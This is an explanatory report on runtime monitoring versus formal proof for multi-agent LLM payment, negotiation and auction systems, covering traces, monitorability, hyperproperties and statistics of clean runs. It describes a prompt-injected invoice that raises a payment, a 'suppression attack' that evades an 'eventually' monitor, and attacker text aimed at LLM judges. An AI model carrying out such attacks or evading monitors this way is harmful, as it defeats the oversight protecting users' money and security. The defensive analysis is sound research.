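# What runtime checks on LLM agent messages can establish, compared with formal proof

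## Agent messages, traces and two kinds of checking

Runtime checking and formal verification are two ways to check whether a computer system follows a rule. In runtime checking, which researchers usually call runtime verification, a program reads a record of what the system does and compares it with the rule. In formal verification, engineers describe the system mathematically and use a tool to prove that no behavior the description allows breaks the rule. Model checking, a main branch of formal verification, dates from the early 1980s, and runtime verification took its name from a workshop in 2001. Developers now apply both to systems in which several large language models (LLMs) exchange messages and act on them, for instance by ordering goods or moving money. Their results can look similar, but "no violations found" covers only the behavior in the record, while "no violations possible"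 covers all behavior the mathematical description allows.

### Agents, messages and tool calls

An LLM agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act as well as write. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe the model as selecting and ordering the actions, which may be tool calls, sub-tasks or robot movements. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, for a program to perform a named operation with given arguments. The model only writes the request, and the surrounding software reads it, runs the program and adds the result to the model's next input.

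Many agents make such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connection each new data source had required. An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name and a schema for its arguments. According to the MCP documentation, the language model can find and call these tools by itself, though a person should always be able to refuse a call. A sample call in the project's July 28 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains little more than the method "tools/call", the tool name "search" and the argument "otters".

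The current version of the protocol dates from July, and the next is due on March 30, 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). The July version also removed sessions, so each request now travels on its own, with the protocol version and the client's identity attached. A server that has to connect two calls, such as two additions to the same shopping basket, gives out an identifier that the language model has to send back. Because a request doesn't include a record of earlier ones, anyone checking a rule about order, such as "approve before paying", has to keep that record somewhere else.

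The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers messages between agents. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent sends it a message containing text, files or structured data. The receiver may then open a task, which has an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". The task's output is called an artifact. The sender does not see the receiver's tools, memory or plan. Most real systems would use both A2A and MCP. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, give the example of a restaurant's agent that negotiates with suppliers' agents over A2A and looks up its own stock through MCP.

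Before letting such agents handle real money, developers can run them in simulation. The agents are the real ones, or close to it, while ordinary programs or other language models stand in for the bank, the suppliers and the user. One participant may play the attacker. For example, a simulated supplier might send an invoice with a hidden instruction to raise the amount, so that the developers can see how the buying agent responds. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) pairs its checking program with an "attack driver" that feeds in hostile inputs. The rules it checks come from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

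### A payment and its log

For example, a small firm might use two agents to make payments. The user approves a payee and an amount. A buying agent then requests the payment over A2A, and a payments agent makes it by calling the bank's tool through MCP. The firm wants the payments agent to make only payments the user has approved.

We can make that precise with two sets. *Approved* contains every pair of payee and amount that the user has approved so far. *Paid* contains every pair for which the bank has reported a completed payment. The rule is Paid ⊆ Approved, meaning that every member of Paid is also a member of Approved. Here is the log of an uneventful run, with both sets shown after each line.

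| Line | From | To | Event | Approved | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | buying agent | approve Alder Paper, $120 | (Alder Paper, $120) | empty |
| 2 | buying agent | payments agent | request payment to Alder Paper, $120 | (Alder Paper, $120) | empty |
| 3 | payments agent | bank tool | call "pay" with Alder Paper, $120 | (Alder Paper, $120) | empty |
| 4 | bank tool | payments agent | result: Alder Paper, $120 paid | (Alder Paper, $120) | (Alder Paper, $120) |
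| 5 | payments agent | buying agent | task completed | (Alder Paper, $120) | (Alder Paper, $120) |

If the attacker's invoice works and the buying agent requests $1,200, lines 2 to 4 carry the new amount, and at line 4 Paid gains a pair that Approved lacks. Each of those messages would look ordinary on its own. The request at line 2 is well formed and names a real supplier, and it is wrong only because it disagrees with line 1. For the same reason, *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* treats compliance as a property of the whole stream of events, which a filter that handles one message at a time cannot express.

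In the example, only the user's own act at line 1 adds a pair to Approved. If the buying agent writes to the payments agent that "the user has agreed to $1,200", Approved does not change. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states the general principle that a language model's statement that an action has approval is not evidence of approval. Real payment systems can use stronger evidence than a log line. Jones and Blount mention AP2, a payments protocol that works alongside A2A and carries verifiable proof that someone authorized the purchase.

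### Traces, properties and monitors

The log is a small trace. A trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and their results in one run. In Ferrando's definition, a trace is a finite sequence of events in the order they reach the checking program, and each event has an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and some data. That order may differ from the order of the timestamps, which matters if an approval and a payment come from different machines.

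A property is a condition that each trace either meets or fails, so it can be defined mathematically as the set of traces that meet it. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches. In the payment example, the state is the current content of the two sets, and the invariant is Paid ⊆ Approved. Every invariant gives a property, the set of traces in which every state meets the condition. If the payments agent pays at ten o'clock and the user approves the same payment at eleven, the trace violates this property, even though Paid ⊆ Approved holds again after the approval. A specification is a precise written statement of the properties to check or prove.

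A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports whether the trace has violated a property. In Ferrando's formal version, a monitor has a set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for moving to a new state at each observation, and a function that turns the current state into a verdict. A monitor for the payment rule starts with an empty list of approvals. When an approval arrives from the user, the monitor adds the pair to the list. When the bank reports a payment, the monitor looks up the pair and reports a violation if it is missing.

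A monitor checks many properties by repeating the same procedure for each one. The algorithm in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) appends each new event to the trace and evaluates every property on the result. When a property is violated, the algorithm records the violation and pauses the agent, undoes the step or calls for help. It also allows for a third verdict, "inconclusive", which many monitors need. A monitor that reacts to line 4 of the log reacts after the payment has been made. To prevent the payment, it would have to act as a gate, holding the call at line 3 until it reached a verdict.

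Runtime checking differs from ordinary testing in that it needs no expected output. In an ordinary test, someone chooses an input and writes down the expected output, and the test passes if the actual output matches. That works poorly for LLM agents, because the same input can lead to differently worded messages, and sometimes to different actions, on different runs. The payment monitor can check any trace, regardless of how the buying agent words its messages or how long the run is. It can therefore keep working after deployment, on runs that no tester thought of. Testing and monitoring can also be combined by attaching a monitor to a simulation, so that the test scenario produces the run and the monitor checks it.

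A monitor in this sense also differs from a second language model that reads the log and judges it. Developers often use such judges, and for some questions they have little choice, since nobody has a precise definition of a rude reply or a foolish purchase. But a judge's verdict does not follow from a definition. It may change with the wording of the prompt, and the log may contain text that an attacker wrote to influence the judge. The payment monitor applies the same comparison every time, and anyone can work out by hand what it should report. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses one of the simplest possible checks of this kind as a baseline for language-model judges, which compares whether the task called for a write with whether the trace contains one.

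Some systems fall between the two kinds of checking. GuardAgent, which the same paper describes, uses a separate agent to turn a policy into checking code and then runs the code. The check is a program, but what it tests depends on how a language model translated the policy.

### Models, model checkers and provers

Formal verification starts from a model, a mathematical description of everything the system might do. (The word has only this meaning here; the neural network is always the language model.) A model of the payment system could have three sets, Approved, Requested and Paid, all empty at the start, and three kinds of step:

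- The user approves any pair, which joins Approved.
- The buying agent requests any pair, which joins Requested.
- The payments agent pays a pair, which joins Paid, provided the pair is already in both Requested and Approved.

The second step allows the buying agent to make any request, including one an attacker might persuade it to make, because nobody can specify exactly what a language model will request. The third step simplifies the exchange by merging the tool call at line 3 of the log with the bank's answer at line 4.

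A model checker is a program that explores all the states a model can reach, usually within set limits on size. Two payees and three amounts make six possible pairs. Each pair can be in one of five conditions (untouched, approved only, requested only, both, or both and paid), so the model has 5⁶ = 15,625 reachable states. A model checker can confirm in moments that Paid ⊆ Approved holds in every one. If the modeller forgets to require approval in the third step, the checker finds a two-step counterexample in which the buying agent requests a pair that nobody approved and the payments agent pays it.

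A prover is a program that constructs or checks a mathematical proof about the model, often with no limit on the model's size. For the payment model, it would prove the rule for any number of payees and amounts, typically by showing that the rule holds at the start and that no step can break it.

A monitor and a prover differ in their logical quantifiers, meaning whether a claim is about this trace, some trace or every trace. Here, τ denotes a trace, P the property and M the model.

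- A monitor answers a question about one trace: has this finite τ violated P?
- A prover establishes a statement about all of them: for every trace τ of M, τ is in P.

If the monitor and the log are both accurate, a reported violation shows that the running system has at least one run that breaks the rule, regardless of what has been proved about a model of the system. If the monitor reports nothing, the developers have learned only that this run has followed the rule so far. Even ten thousand clean runs do not show that every possible run is clean, unless something further connects the observed runs to the rest.

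The prover's result covers every trace of M, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as M allows for them. But M is a description that somebody wrote, whereas a monitor reads the log of the running system, with whatever bugs that system has. If the real payments agent can pay without checking Approved, the firm can lose its money even though the proof is correct.

Neither method can show that the specification is right, because both take it as given. The payment rule, for example, already contains a mistake. Suppose the payments agent makes the call at line 3 twice, and the bank pays Alder Paper $120 both times, though the user approved only one payment. Paid is a set, so it does not count repetitions. After the second payment it still contains only the pair (Alder Paper, $120), which is in Approved, and the monitor reports no violation. Even if the model included repeat payments,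 a prover would still correctly prove Paid ⊆ Approved. To rule out the double payment, someone has to notice the gap and write a different specification, such as one that gives each approval an order number and allows at most one payment per number. Dantas and colleagues treat writing the requirements as a separate stage before verification and enforcement, and an error in that stage carries into everything after it.

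## What a monitor can conclude from one run

A monitor usually has to give its verdict before the run is over. The payment log may be clean at line 5, but a later message could still break a rule. Researchers therefore define a monitor's verdicts by how the trace could continue.

### Bad prefixes and three verdicts

A finite trace u is bad for a property P if no continuation of u satisfies P, and good for P if every continuation does. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, gives the formal version:

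- u is bad for P if uw ∉ P for every infinite sequence of events w.
- u is good for P if uw ∈ P for every infinite sequence of events w.

A monitor reports "violated" if every possible continuation of the trace so far violates the property, "satisfied" if every continuation satisfies it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Later events cannot change a "violated" or "satisfied" verdict. The continuations are infinite because a deployed system has no fixed last event.

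Below, the payment monitor checks two runs, the clean one and the one in which the attacker's invoice succeeds. The rule is still Paid ⊆ Approved.

| Line | Clean run | Verdict | Attacked run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user approves $120 | inconclusive | user approves $120 | inconclusive |
| 2 | buying agent requests $120 | inconclusive | buying agent requests $1,200 | inconclusive |
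| 3 | payments agent calls "pay" with $120 | inconclusive | payments agent calls "pay" with $1,200 | inconclusive |
| 4 | bank reports $120 paid | inconclusive | bank reports $1,200 paid | violated |
| 5 | task completed | inconclusive | task completed | violated |

In the attacked run, the verdict changes at line 4, not line 3. When the payments agent calls the bank at line 3, the trace can still continue in ways that keep the rule, because the bank may refuse or the user may approve $1,200 before the payment goes through. A stricter rule, that no agent may even call "pay" for an unapproved pair, would make the trace bad at line 3. Developers who want to stop the payment need the stricter rule.

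In the clean run the verdict never changes, because after line 5 the payments agent could still send money to a stranger or do nothing more. A green tick on the monitor's display would mean "no violation so far". In the small model, however, the monitor could report "satisfied" once the user has approved all six possible pairs of payee and amount, because no payment could then break the rule. With real payees and amounts, there is always another unapproved pair.

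If the firm switches the system off after line 5, the trace is complete, and the monitor can establish that this run followed the rule. That does not prove that the invariant holds, because the run passes through only four of the small model's 15,625 reachable states.

### Which rules a monitor can decide

Many monitoring tools use rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and F means "eventually". The formula a U b means that a holds until b happens, and that b does happen. The weaker formula a W b also allows a to hold forever without b happening.

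| Rule | Formula | Can a finite log show a violation? | Can it show that the rule is satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment before approval | ¬paid(x) W approved(x), for every pair x | Yes, every violation | Only after approval of every possible pair |
| The firm eventually pays Alder Paper | F paid | No | Yes |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | G(request → F answer) | No | No |
| Every request gets an answer within 60 seconds | G(request → F≤60 answer) | Yes, every violation | No |

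The payment rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation can be detected after finitely many events. Many ordering rules for agents are also safety properties. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a transaction agent that must not invest before a planning agent has calculated the risk. Any run that breaks such a rule contains a first wrong event, and the monitor can raise an alarm at that event.

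A small change in a rule's formula can determine whether a monitor can catch every violation. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks the plans of an agent that works as a junior analyst in a security operations center. One of its rules requires the agent to confirm a host before isolating it. The formula uses U ("until"), which forbids isolation until confirmation but also requires the confirmation to happen at some point. An agent that never confirms or isolates a host therefore breaks the rule, but no finite log can prove the violation because the confirmation could still come later. With W ("weak until"), which doesn't require the confirmation to happen, that agent complies and the monitor can catch every violation.

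By contrast, a log can confirm an "eventually" rule but cannot refute it, however long the log is. Line 4 of the clean log, for example, confirms that the firm eventually pays Alder Paper. An attacker can exploit this limit. *CaMeLoT* includes a "suppression attack" in which the agent never isolates the compromised host, and a monitor waiting for the isolation would never report a violation. *CaMeLoT* instead checks the agent's complete plan, where the missing step is visible.

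Bauer uses "every request eventually gets an answer" as the standard example of a rule a monitor cannot decide. A pending request may still get an answer, and even if the agents have answered every request so far, the next one may go unanswered. So every finite trace has a continuation that satisfies the rule and one that violates it.

If a rule requires every request to get an answer eventually, a monitor can't detect a violation unless the rule also sets a deadline. With a deadline of 60 seconds, the monitor can report a violation once that time has passed without an answer. It needs a clock to do this, because an agent that has gone silent produces no events. The deadline also makes the rule stricter, since an answer after 61 seconds would have satisfied the original rule but violates the new one. Developers have to decide whether to count such a late answer as a failure.

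Simulations generally stop after some number of turns. A monitor that has access to the end of the trace can decide any of these rules for that trace, but "eventually" then means "before the simulation stopped". If the testers stop at turn 20 and the answer would have come at turn 21, the violation is partly a result of the turn limit they chose.

### Where definitions of monitorability differ

Bauer calls a property P monitorable if a verdict always remains possible:

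for every finite trace u there is a finite trace v such that uv is good or bad for P.

Safety properties pass this test, and so does "the firm eventually pays Alder Paper", but the request-and-answer rule fails it. Bauer also proved that deciding whether an LTL formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete, so a tool can't be expected to decide this with a quick check of the formula's shape.

Other researchers use "monitorable" differently. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues write in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that the field has no generally accepted definition and that some frequently cited ones contain serious errors. Part of the disagreement arises because Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability only relative to a particular finite trace, so later authors had to choose whether a verdict must be reachable from every trace or only from some trace. Consider the rule "the order completes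 before any failure, or the agent keeps sending status reports forever". At the start of a run, the monitor may still reach a verdict, because the order may complete. If a failure comes first, the monitor can never reach one. The rule is therefore monitorable under the looser definition but not under Bauer's stricter one.

Some authors use a stricter definition than Bauer's and accept only safety properties, for which a monitor can catch every violation. They reject "no failure ever occurs, and the order eventually completes", which Bauer's definition accepts. A monitor for this rule will report any failure, but it will miss a run in which nothing fails and the order never completes. Other authors use a looser definition that lets a monitor report "satisfied at the moment" and retract it later. Under that definition, a monitor can monitor any property.

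Aceto and colleagues arrange these definitions by what the monitor guarantees. The weakest guarantee is that the monitor never gives a wrong verdict, which a monitor can meet by giving no verdicts at all. The strongest is that it detects every satisfaction and every violation. They show that if runs may stop at any point, this is possible only for the two trivial properties, the one that every trace meets and the one that no trace meets. So saying that a tool "can monitor" a rule means little unless its makers specify which violations it is certain to report.

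The term "liveness" causes similar confusion. Stucki (2020), in *Gray-box Monitorability of Hyperproperties*, lists liveness properties as monitorable, with "is there eventually coffee?" as the example, while Bauer says that most liveness properties in the literature are not. Both are right, but about different examples. Peled and Havelund, in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, address this in practice with algorithms that work out which verdicts are still possible, both before and during the run.

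### Rules that compare runs

Some requirements can only be checked by comparing traces. Suppose the user tells the buying agent that the firm will pay at most $150, and wants to keep that limit from the supplier. The agent offers $140. A monitor can't tell from the log whether the limit influenced the offer, because the agent might have offered $140 whatever the limit was. To find out, the developers would have to run the same negotiation with a different limit. If the agent offers $190 when the limit is $200, its offers give the supplier information about the limit.

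A single-run monitor can catch cruder leaks, such as a message that contains the limit itself. *AgentSecBench* (2026) includes a roughly similar test, which places a secret that the caller has no right to see in the agent's context and checks for unauthorized output. The secret may still influence the messages of an agent that passes.

The requirement that a secret must not affect what an observer sees is called noninterference. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, traces it to work by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982. One common version, which Stucki uses, quantifies over two runs π₁ and π₂:

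for all π₁ and π₂: if their public inputs are equal, their public outputs are equal.

In 2008 Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for conditions like this one. A property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A system has the hyperproperty if the set of all its possible traces is one of those sets.

Full noninterference would be too strict for the buying agent, because its offers must depend on the limit at least enough to stay below it. Definitions for real systems therefore permit some information flow. *AgentSecBench*, for instance, defines noninterference "with permitted leakage".

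Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, used paired runs to test a form of noninterference in security benchmarks. Instead of a secret, they varied an irrelevant detail, the random seed that Python uses to order its sets. This seed should not affect whether a benchmark records an attack as successful. They ran an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B on 400 test cases, on a server that gives identical results for identical runs, then repeated the runs with only the seed changed. The outcome changed in 59 cases. Across seven agents, changing the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's outcomes. The seed affected outcomes because it determined the order in which the agent saw its tools, including the attacker's tool.

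Each of those runs was reproducible, so examining only one of them would not have revealed the problem. The comparison was this clear only because the server was deterministic. With ordinary sampling, two runs can differ by chance, so Bounite and Iklassov point out that a violation then has to be shown statistically, from outcome frequencies over repeated runs. They also note that finding no difference between the seeds they tried would not have ruled out a difference with other seeds.

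### Monitoring hyperproperties

A monitor for a hyperproperty collects traces from several runs and compares them. The conclusions it can draw depend mostly on the hyperproperty's quantifiers. For conditions of the form "for all pairs of runs", it can report a violation as soon as it sees a pair that breaks the condition. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) proves that no finite set of finite traces can establish that such a condition holds, unless the condition is trivial, because the next run may violate it.

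Conditions of the form "for every run there is another run" are much harder. Goguen and Meseguer's original noninterference is an example when written this way:

for every π there is a π′ in which all secret inputs are blank and the public outputs are the same as in π.

Suppose the monitor has recorded the buying agent offering $140 with a limit of $150, but not with the limit left blank. This doesn't establish a violation, since the missing run may still occur. Nor can the monitor establish compliance if every run so far has a partner, since a later run may lack one. Bonakdarpour, Sánchez and Schneider, in *Monitoring Hyperproperties by Combining Static Analysis and Runtime Verification*, conclude that a monitor that observes only the system's behavior cannot monitor this version at all, though it can report violations of the two-run version, which most people would read as the same requirement.

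*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) shows exactly when this happens for a simple class of conditions, which require each run to have some run that matches it at every step. Such a condition is unmonitorable if and only if every state has some possible match and at least one state does not match itself. The proof shows that any finite set of observed traces fits two systems. The first is capable of every conceivable run, so each run has a match and the condition holds. In the second, every observed trace continues with the same self-mismatching state and there are no other runs, so the condition fails. The monitor cannot tell which system it is observing, so it cannot reach a verdict. Noninterference with blank inputs meets both criteria because a state with a real secret does not match itself, but would match a state with the same output and a blank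 secret.

Limiting the number of runs partly solves the problem. If the monitor is configured for exactly 100 runs, it can wait for the last one and then check whether each has its partner, as Finkbeiner and colleagues describe. But the verdict applies only to those 100 runs, not to the system that produced them.

The more useful remedy is to give the monitor information about the system. Stucki and colleagues did this for data minimization, the GDPR principle that a program should process only the data it needs. A piece of data is needed if changing it could change the result, but a log of actual inputs may never contain the two runs that would show this. Their monitor uses a program analyzer to search for runs missing from those it has observed. When the analysis isn't precise enough, the monitor returns "inconclusive".

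Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) generalize the idea in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* by giving the monitor a generator, a function that constructs the traces it would otherwise have to wait for. For the monitor to report violations correctly, the generator must construct at least every relevant run the system can produce. Then, if no constructed run matches the observed one, no real run does either.

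It is safe to assume that a language model may send any message, but a generator based on that assumption is useless because there is always a match among all possible messages, so the monitor would never report anything. The software around the model is a better source of knowledge. If the code never passes the price limit to the agent that writes to suppliers, directly or through another agent, that agent's messages can't depend on the limit. However, this is an argument about the code and belongs to the methods of proof.

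In a simulation, developers choose the secret, so they can run several copies of the same scenario with different secrets and compare the messages as they arrive. A difference between the copies can expose a leak. If the messages match, that result covers only the secrets the developers tried.

### Bids that nobody made

Auctions pose a similar problem, and agents that buy and sell for their users will run into it. An auction is strategy-proof if no bidder can ever do better than to bid what the item is really worth to them. Write gain(b, B) for what a bidder with true value v gains by bidding b when the others bid B. The requirement is:

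gain(v, B) ≥ gain(b, B), for every value v, every alternative bid b and all possible bids B of the others.

An auction log contains one bid from each bidder, but the formula compares that bid with all the bids the bidder did not make.

For example, suppose three bidders value an item at $40, $65 and $90, and bid exactly that. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the winner pays $65 and gains $25. If the winner had bid $75 or $100, they would have gained the same $25, and if they had bid $60, they would have lost the item. With the same three bids in a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid of $90 and gains nothing, though a bid of $66 would have gained $24. Only the second-price auction is strategy-proof, but neither log shows a violation, because each contains three honest bids and a price that follows the auction's rule.

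A monitor given the auction rule can establish more, because it can calculate what would have happened with other bids. It can also check in every auction that the price equals the highest losing bid. Showing that the auction is strategy-proof still requires an argument that logs can't provide. In a second-price auction, the other bids fix the price, and a bidder's own bid only decides whether they buy at that price. A bidder who bids their true value buys when the price is below that value and doesn't buy when it is above, so no other bid would give them a better result. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests a similar explanation on LLM bidders, describing the payment as a "price to win" that the other bids set.

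The reasoning assumes that the other bids do not depend on the bidder's own. If the auctioneer shows the $90 bid to an accomplice, who then bids $89, the price is still the highest losing bid, so the monitor's check passes. But the winner has paid $24 too much and would have done better to bid less. Whether the auction is strategy-proof therefore depends partly on the secrecy of the bids, which is itself a hyperproperty.

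### A message checker for negotiating agents

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a checker for bargaining and auctions between LLM agents and measured its effects. The checker, a gate in this report's terms, is a program that reads each A2A message before delivery. If a message breaks a hard rule, the checker returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, the checker passes it on with a note. It also logs everything.

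The paper calls these rules invariants over messages. In bargaining, turn numbers must go up by one, the shares of an issue may not add up to more than the whole, and nobody may move the deadline. An agent may not make an offer that is worse for itself twice in a row without giving a reason. In the auction, only the auctioneer may receive bids before the close, the winner must pay the second-price amount, and each revealed bid must match a cryptographic commitment made earlier. A program can check all of these rules on a single trace.

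In the bargaining task, two agents divided two goods, A and B, with 100 units of each. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total of 400 points. An even split looks fair but yields only 300, an efficiency of 0.75. Albayaydh and Zhao used two older models from Meta and ran 30 trials in each of three conditions: free conversation, the message format without the checker, and the format with the checker.

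| Language model | Condition | Trials with agreement | Mean efficiency of agreements | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | format, no checker | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | format and checker | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | format, no checker | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
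| Llama 4 Scout | format and checker | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

The checker hardly changed the average result. Albayaydh and Zhao say its main effect was to make results more consistent, and they call this the most robust finding in their data. That seems right for one model at most. They report no significance test, but the published figures are enough for a rough one. With 30 trials on each side, a variance ratio above about 2.1 would be unusual by chance, at least if the scores are roughly normally distributed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the variance without the checker is 3.4 times the variance with it. For Llama 4 Scout, the ratio is 1.3, well within chance. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, part of the improvement only undoes a spread that the message format seems to have introduced, since free conversation had a standard deviation of 0.102. The paper also does not report how often the checker intervened,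 so it's hard to say how it produced the effect.

Most of the structured format's apparent advantage in agreement rate arose because the experimenters' program missed agreements in free conversation. The program looked for the word ACCEPT and for particular phrases. An early version found agreement in only 70% of the smaller model's trials. After a fix and a new run, the figure was 90%. Albayaydh and Zhao then read the three remaining failures themselves and found that two were real agreements, so the true rate was about 97%. A monitor that has to extract its events from free text can make the same errors.

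In the auction task, three agents bid for one item under the second-price rule, with the checker always on. In all 30 trials with each model, the agent that valued the item most won it. But the winning bid equaled the winner's true value in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout and in only 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 around a true value of 90.

Strategy-proofness is a property of the auction rule, which was the same in all 60 trials. Honest bidding was a best response whether or not the agents bid honestly. Albayaydh and Zhao confuse this property with the language models' behavior when they write that strategy-proofness "worked" for one model and not for the other. The trials measured whether each model bid honestly. That finding is still useful, because predicting bids from the theory requires both the rule and bidders that respond to it.

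They also argue that a checking layer could catch a change in bidding behavior after a developer swaps one language model for another. Their layer, as specified, could not do this, because none of its three auction rules refers to a bidder's true value. It was on during all of the smaller model's dishonest bids. The experimenters could tell which bids were honest because they had assigned the values. In a real auction the value is private, and a bid of 75 from an agent that values the item at 90 is a valid message.

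In a third task, three agents had to divide up five jobs. They reached agreement in one of 24 attempts before the day's quota of model calls ran out. All the trials used the same instructions, so the task provides no evidence about the checker.

Albayaydh and Zhao's checker tests individual messages and does not prove anything about all the states the system could reach. They describe this as "trading formal completeness for practicality at the scale and latency budget" of a live system, but they did not measure the delay or the extra cost, so the checker's practicality is expected rather than shown. They also acknowledge that it cannot detect manipulation through ordinary language that keeps to the message format. For example, an agent could persuade its counterpart to accept a bad deal using only messages that pass the check.

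## What many clean simulated runs show

A single clean run shows only that this run followed the rule. Developers therefore repeat the simulation many times. If the monitor never reports a violation, they can calculate an upper limit on how often violations occur. Applying this limit to a system in use requires several further assumptions, some of which often fail for LLM agents.

### The limit from zero violations

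Suppose that each run of the payment simulation breaks the rule with the same probability p, and that the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. By the usual convention, we rule out every p that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

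p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Expected violations in 10,000 runs at that rate |
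|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 75 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

So after 300 clean runs, the firm still can't rule out a violation rate that would produce about 99 unauthorized payments in its next 10,000 runs. That rate is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. To lower the limit to one expected violation in 10,000 runs, the firm would need about 30,000 clean runs, three times as many as it plans to make in use.

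The 95% means that if the true rate is above the limit, a clean record of this length has less than a 5% chance of occurring. The chance that the rate is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the developers had reason to believe beforehand.

The count also applies to only one version of the system. If the developers fix a bug or change the language model after run 200, the earlier runs tested a different system, and strictly the count should restart from zero. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on safety guarantees for agents, makes this point about its own method, where the rules carry over after an update but developers have to estimate the probabilities again from new traces.

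### From clean runs to safe use

To apply the limit to the deployed system, developers would need an argument like this:

1. The monitor reported no violation in n simulated runs.
2. The runs were independent.
3. The inputs resembled those the system will receive in use.
4. The simulation behaves like the real system.
5. Nobody will choose inputs in order to cause a violation.
6. Therefore, with 95% confidence, the violation rate in use is below about 3/n.

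The monitor supplies only the first line, and even that requires a complete log.

The simplest way to lose independence is to repeat a small set of scenarios. If developers run ten scenarios 30 times each and the scenario largely decides the outcome, the 300 runs contain little more information than ten, and the upper limit on the failure rate after ten clean runs is 26%. Counting messages instead of runs causes a similar error. As *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* points out, each step of an agent depends on the context from earlier steps, so 30 runs of ten messages are not 300 independent observations.

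Dependence also matters when developers multiply probabilities. Suppose an attack needs two steps, and each succeeds 1% of the time in separate tests. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds once in 10,000 tries. If both steps succeed exactly when the agent has read a certain document, the attack succeeds once in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this kind to show that limits on average success rates aren't enough. Its results require the limit to hold after every possible history.

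They also show that the same clean record can support very different conclusions about repeated attempts. For example, suppose a dangerous task has four steps, and testers try each step ten times from a prepared starting point. All 40 tries fail. The testers want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the record supports it for only ten. Developers testing the payment system therefore need to know what remains after a failed attack. If a malicious invoice leaves a note in the buying agent's memory, the next one may be more likely to succeed, and runs that always begin with an empty memory won't show the effect.

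Even without an attacker, the violation rate can exceed the limit from simulation if real inputs differ from the simulated ones. Suppose 1% of the simulated invoices are in a foreign currency, so 300 clean runs include three of them. Those three runs put an upper limit of only 63% on the violation rate for foreign-currency invoices. If the firm then opens an office abroad and a fifth of its invoices are in a foreign currency, its overall violation rate could be above 12%, despite the 1% limit from the simulation. Developers can test each kind of input separately if they know which kinds matter.

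### Language models as stand-ins for software

In a simulation, a language model may play the bank or a supplier's ordering system. The simulated bank might then refuse a duplicate payment that the real bank would make, and the runs would look safer than they should. *When Talk Isn't Code* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely a language model playing a piece of software matches the program it writes for the same job.

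Li and colleagues tested 15 language models on four kinds of network software. In simulation mode, the model received one network message per conversation turn and answered as the software would. In development mode, the same model wrote a Python program, which then ran in a sandbox. Both modes used the same 51 cases, 26 of them attacks, and ordinary programs checked the outcomes. Each setting was repeated three times, giving 9,360 simulated case runs and 8,661 case runs against 641 model-written programs.

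The table gives the median attack success rate across language models, followed by the range, when both modes had the full security specification.

| Software | Language model plays it | Language model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver (finds the address for a domain name) | 13% (12–42%) | 15% (11–23%) |
| Reassembly of split data packets | 4% (0–31%) | 0% (0–19%) |
| HTTP forwarder | 0% (0–17%) | 0% (0–25%) |
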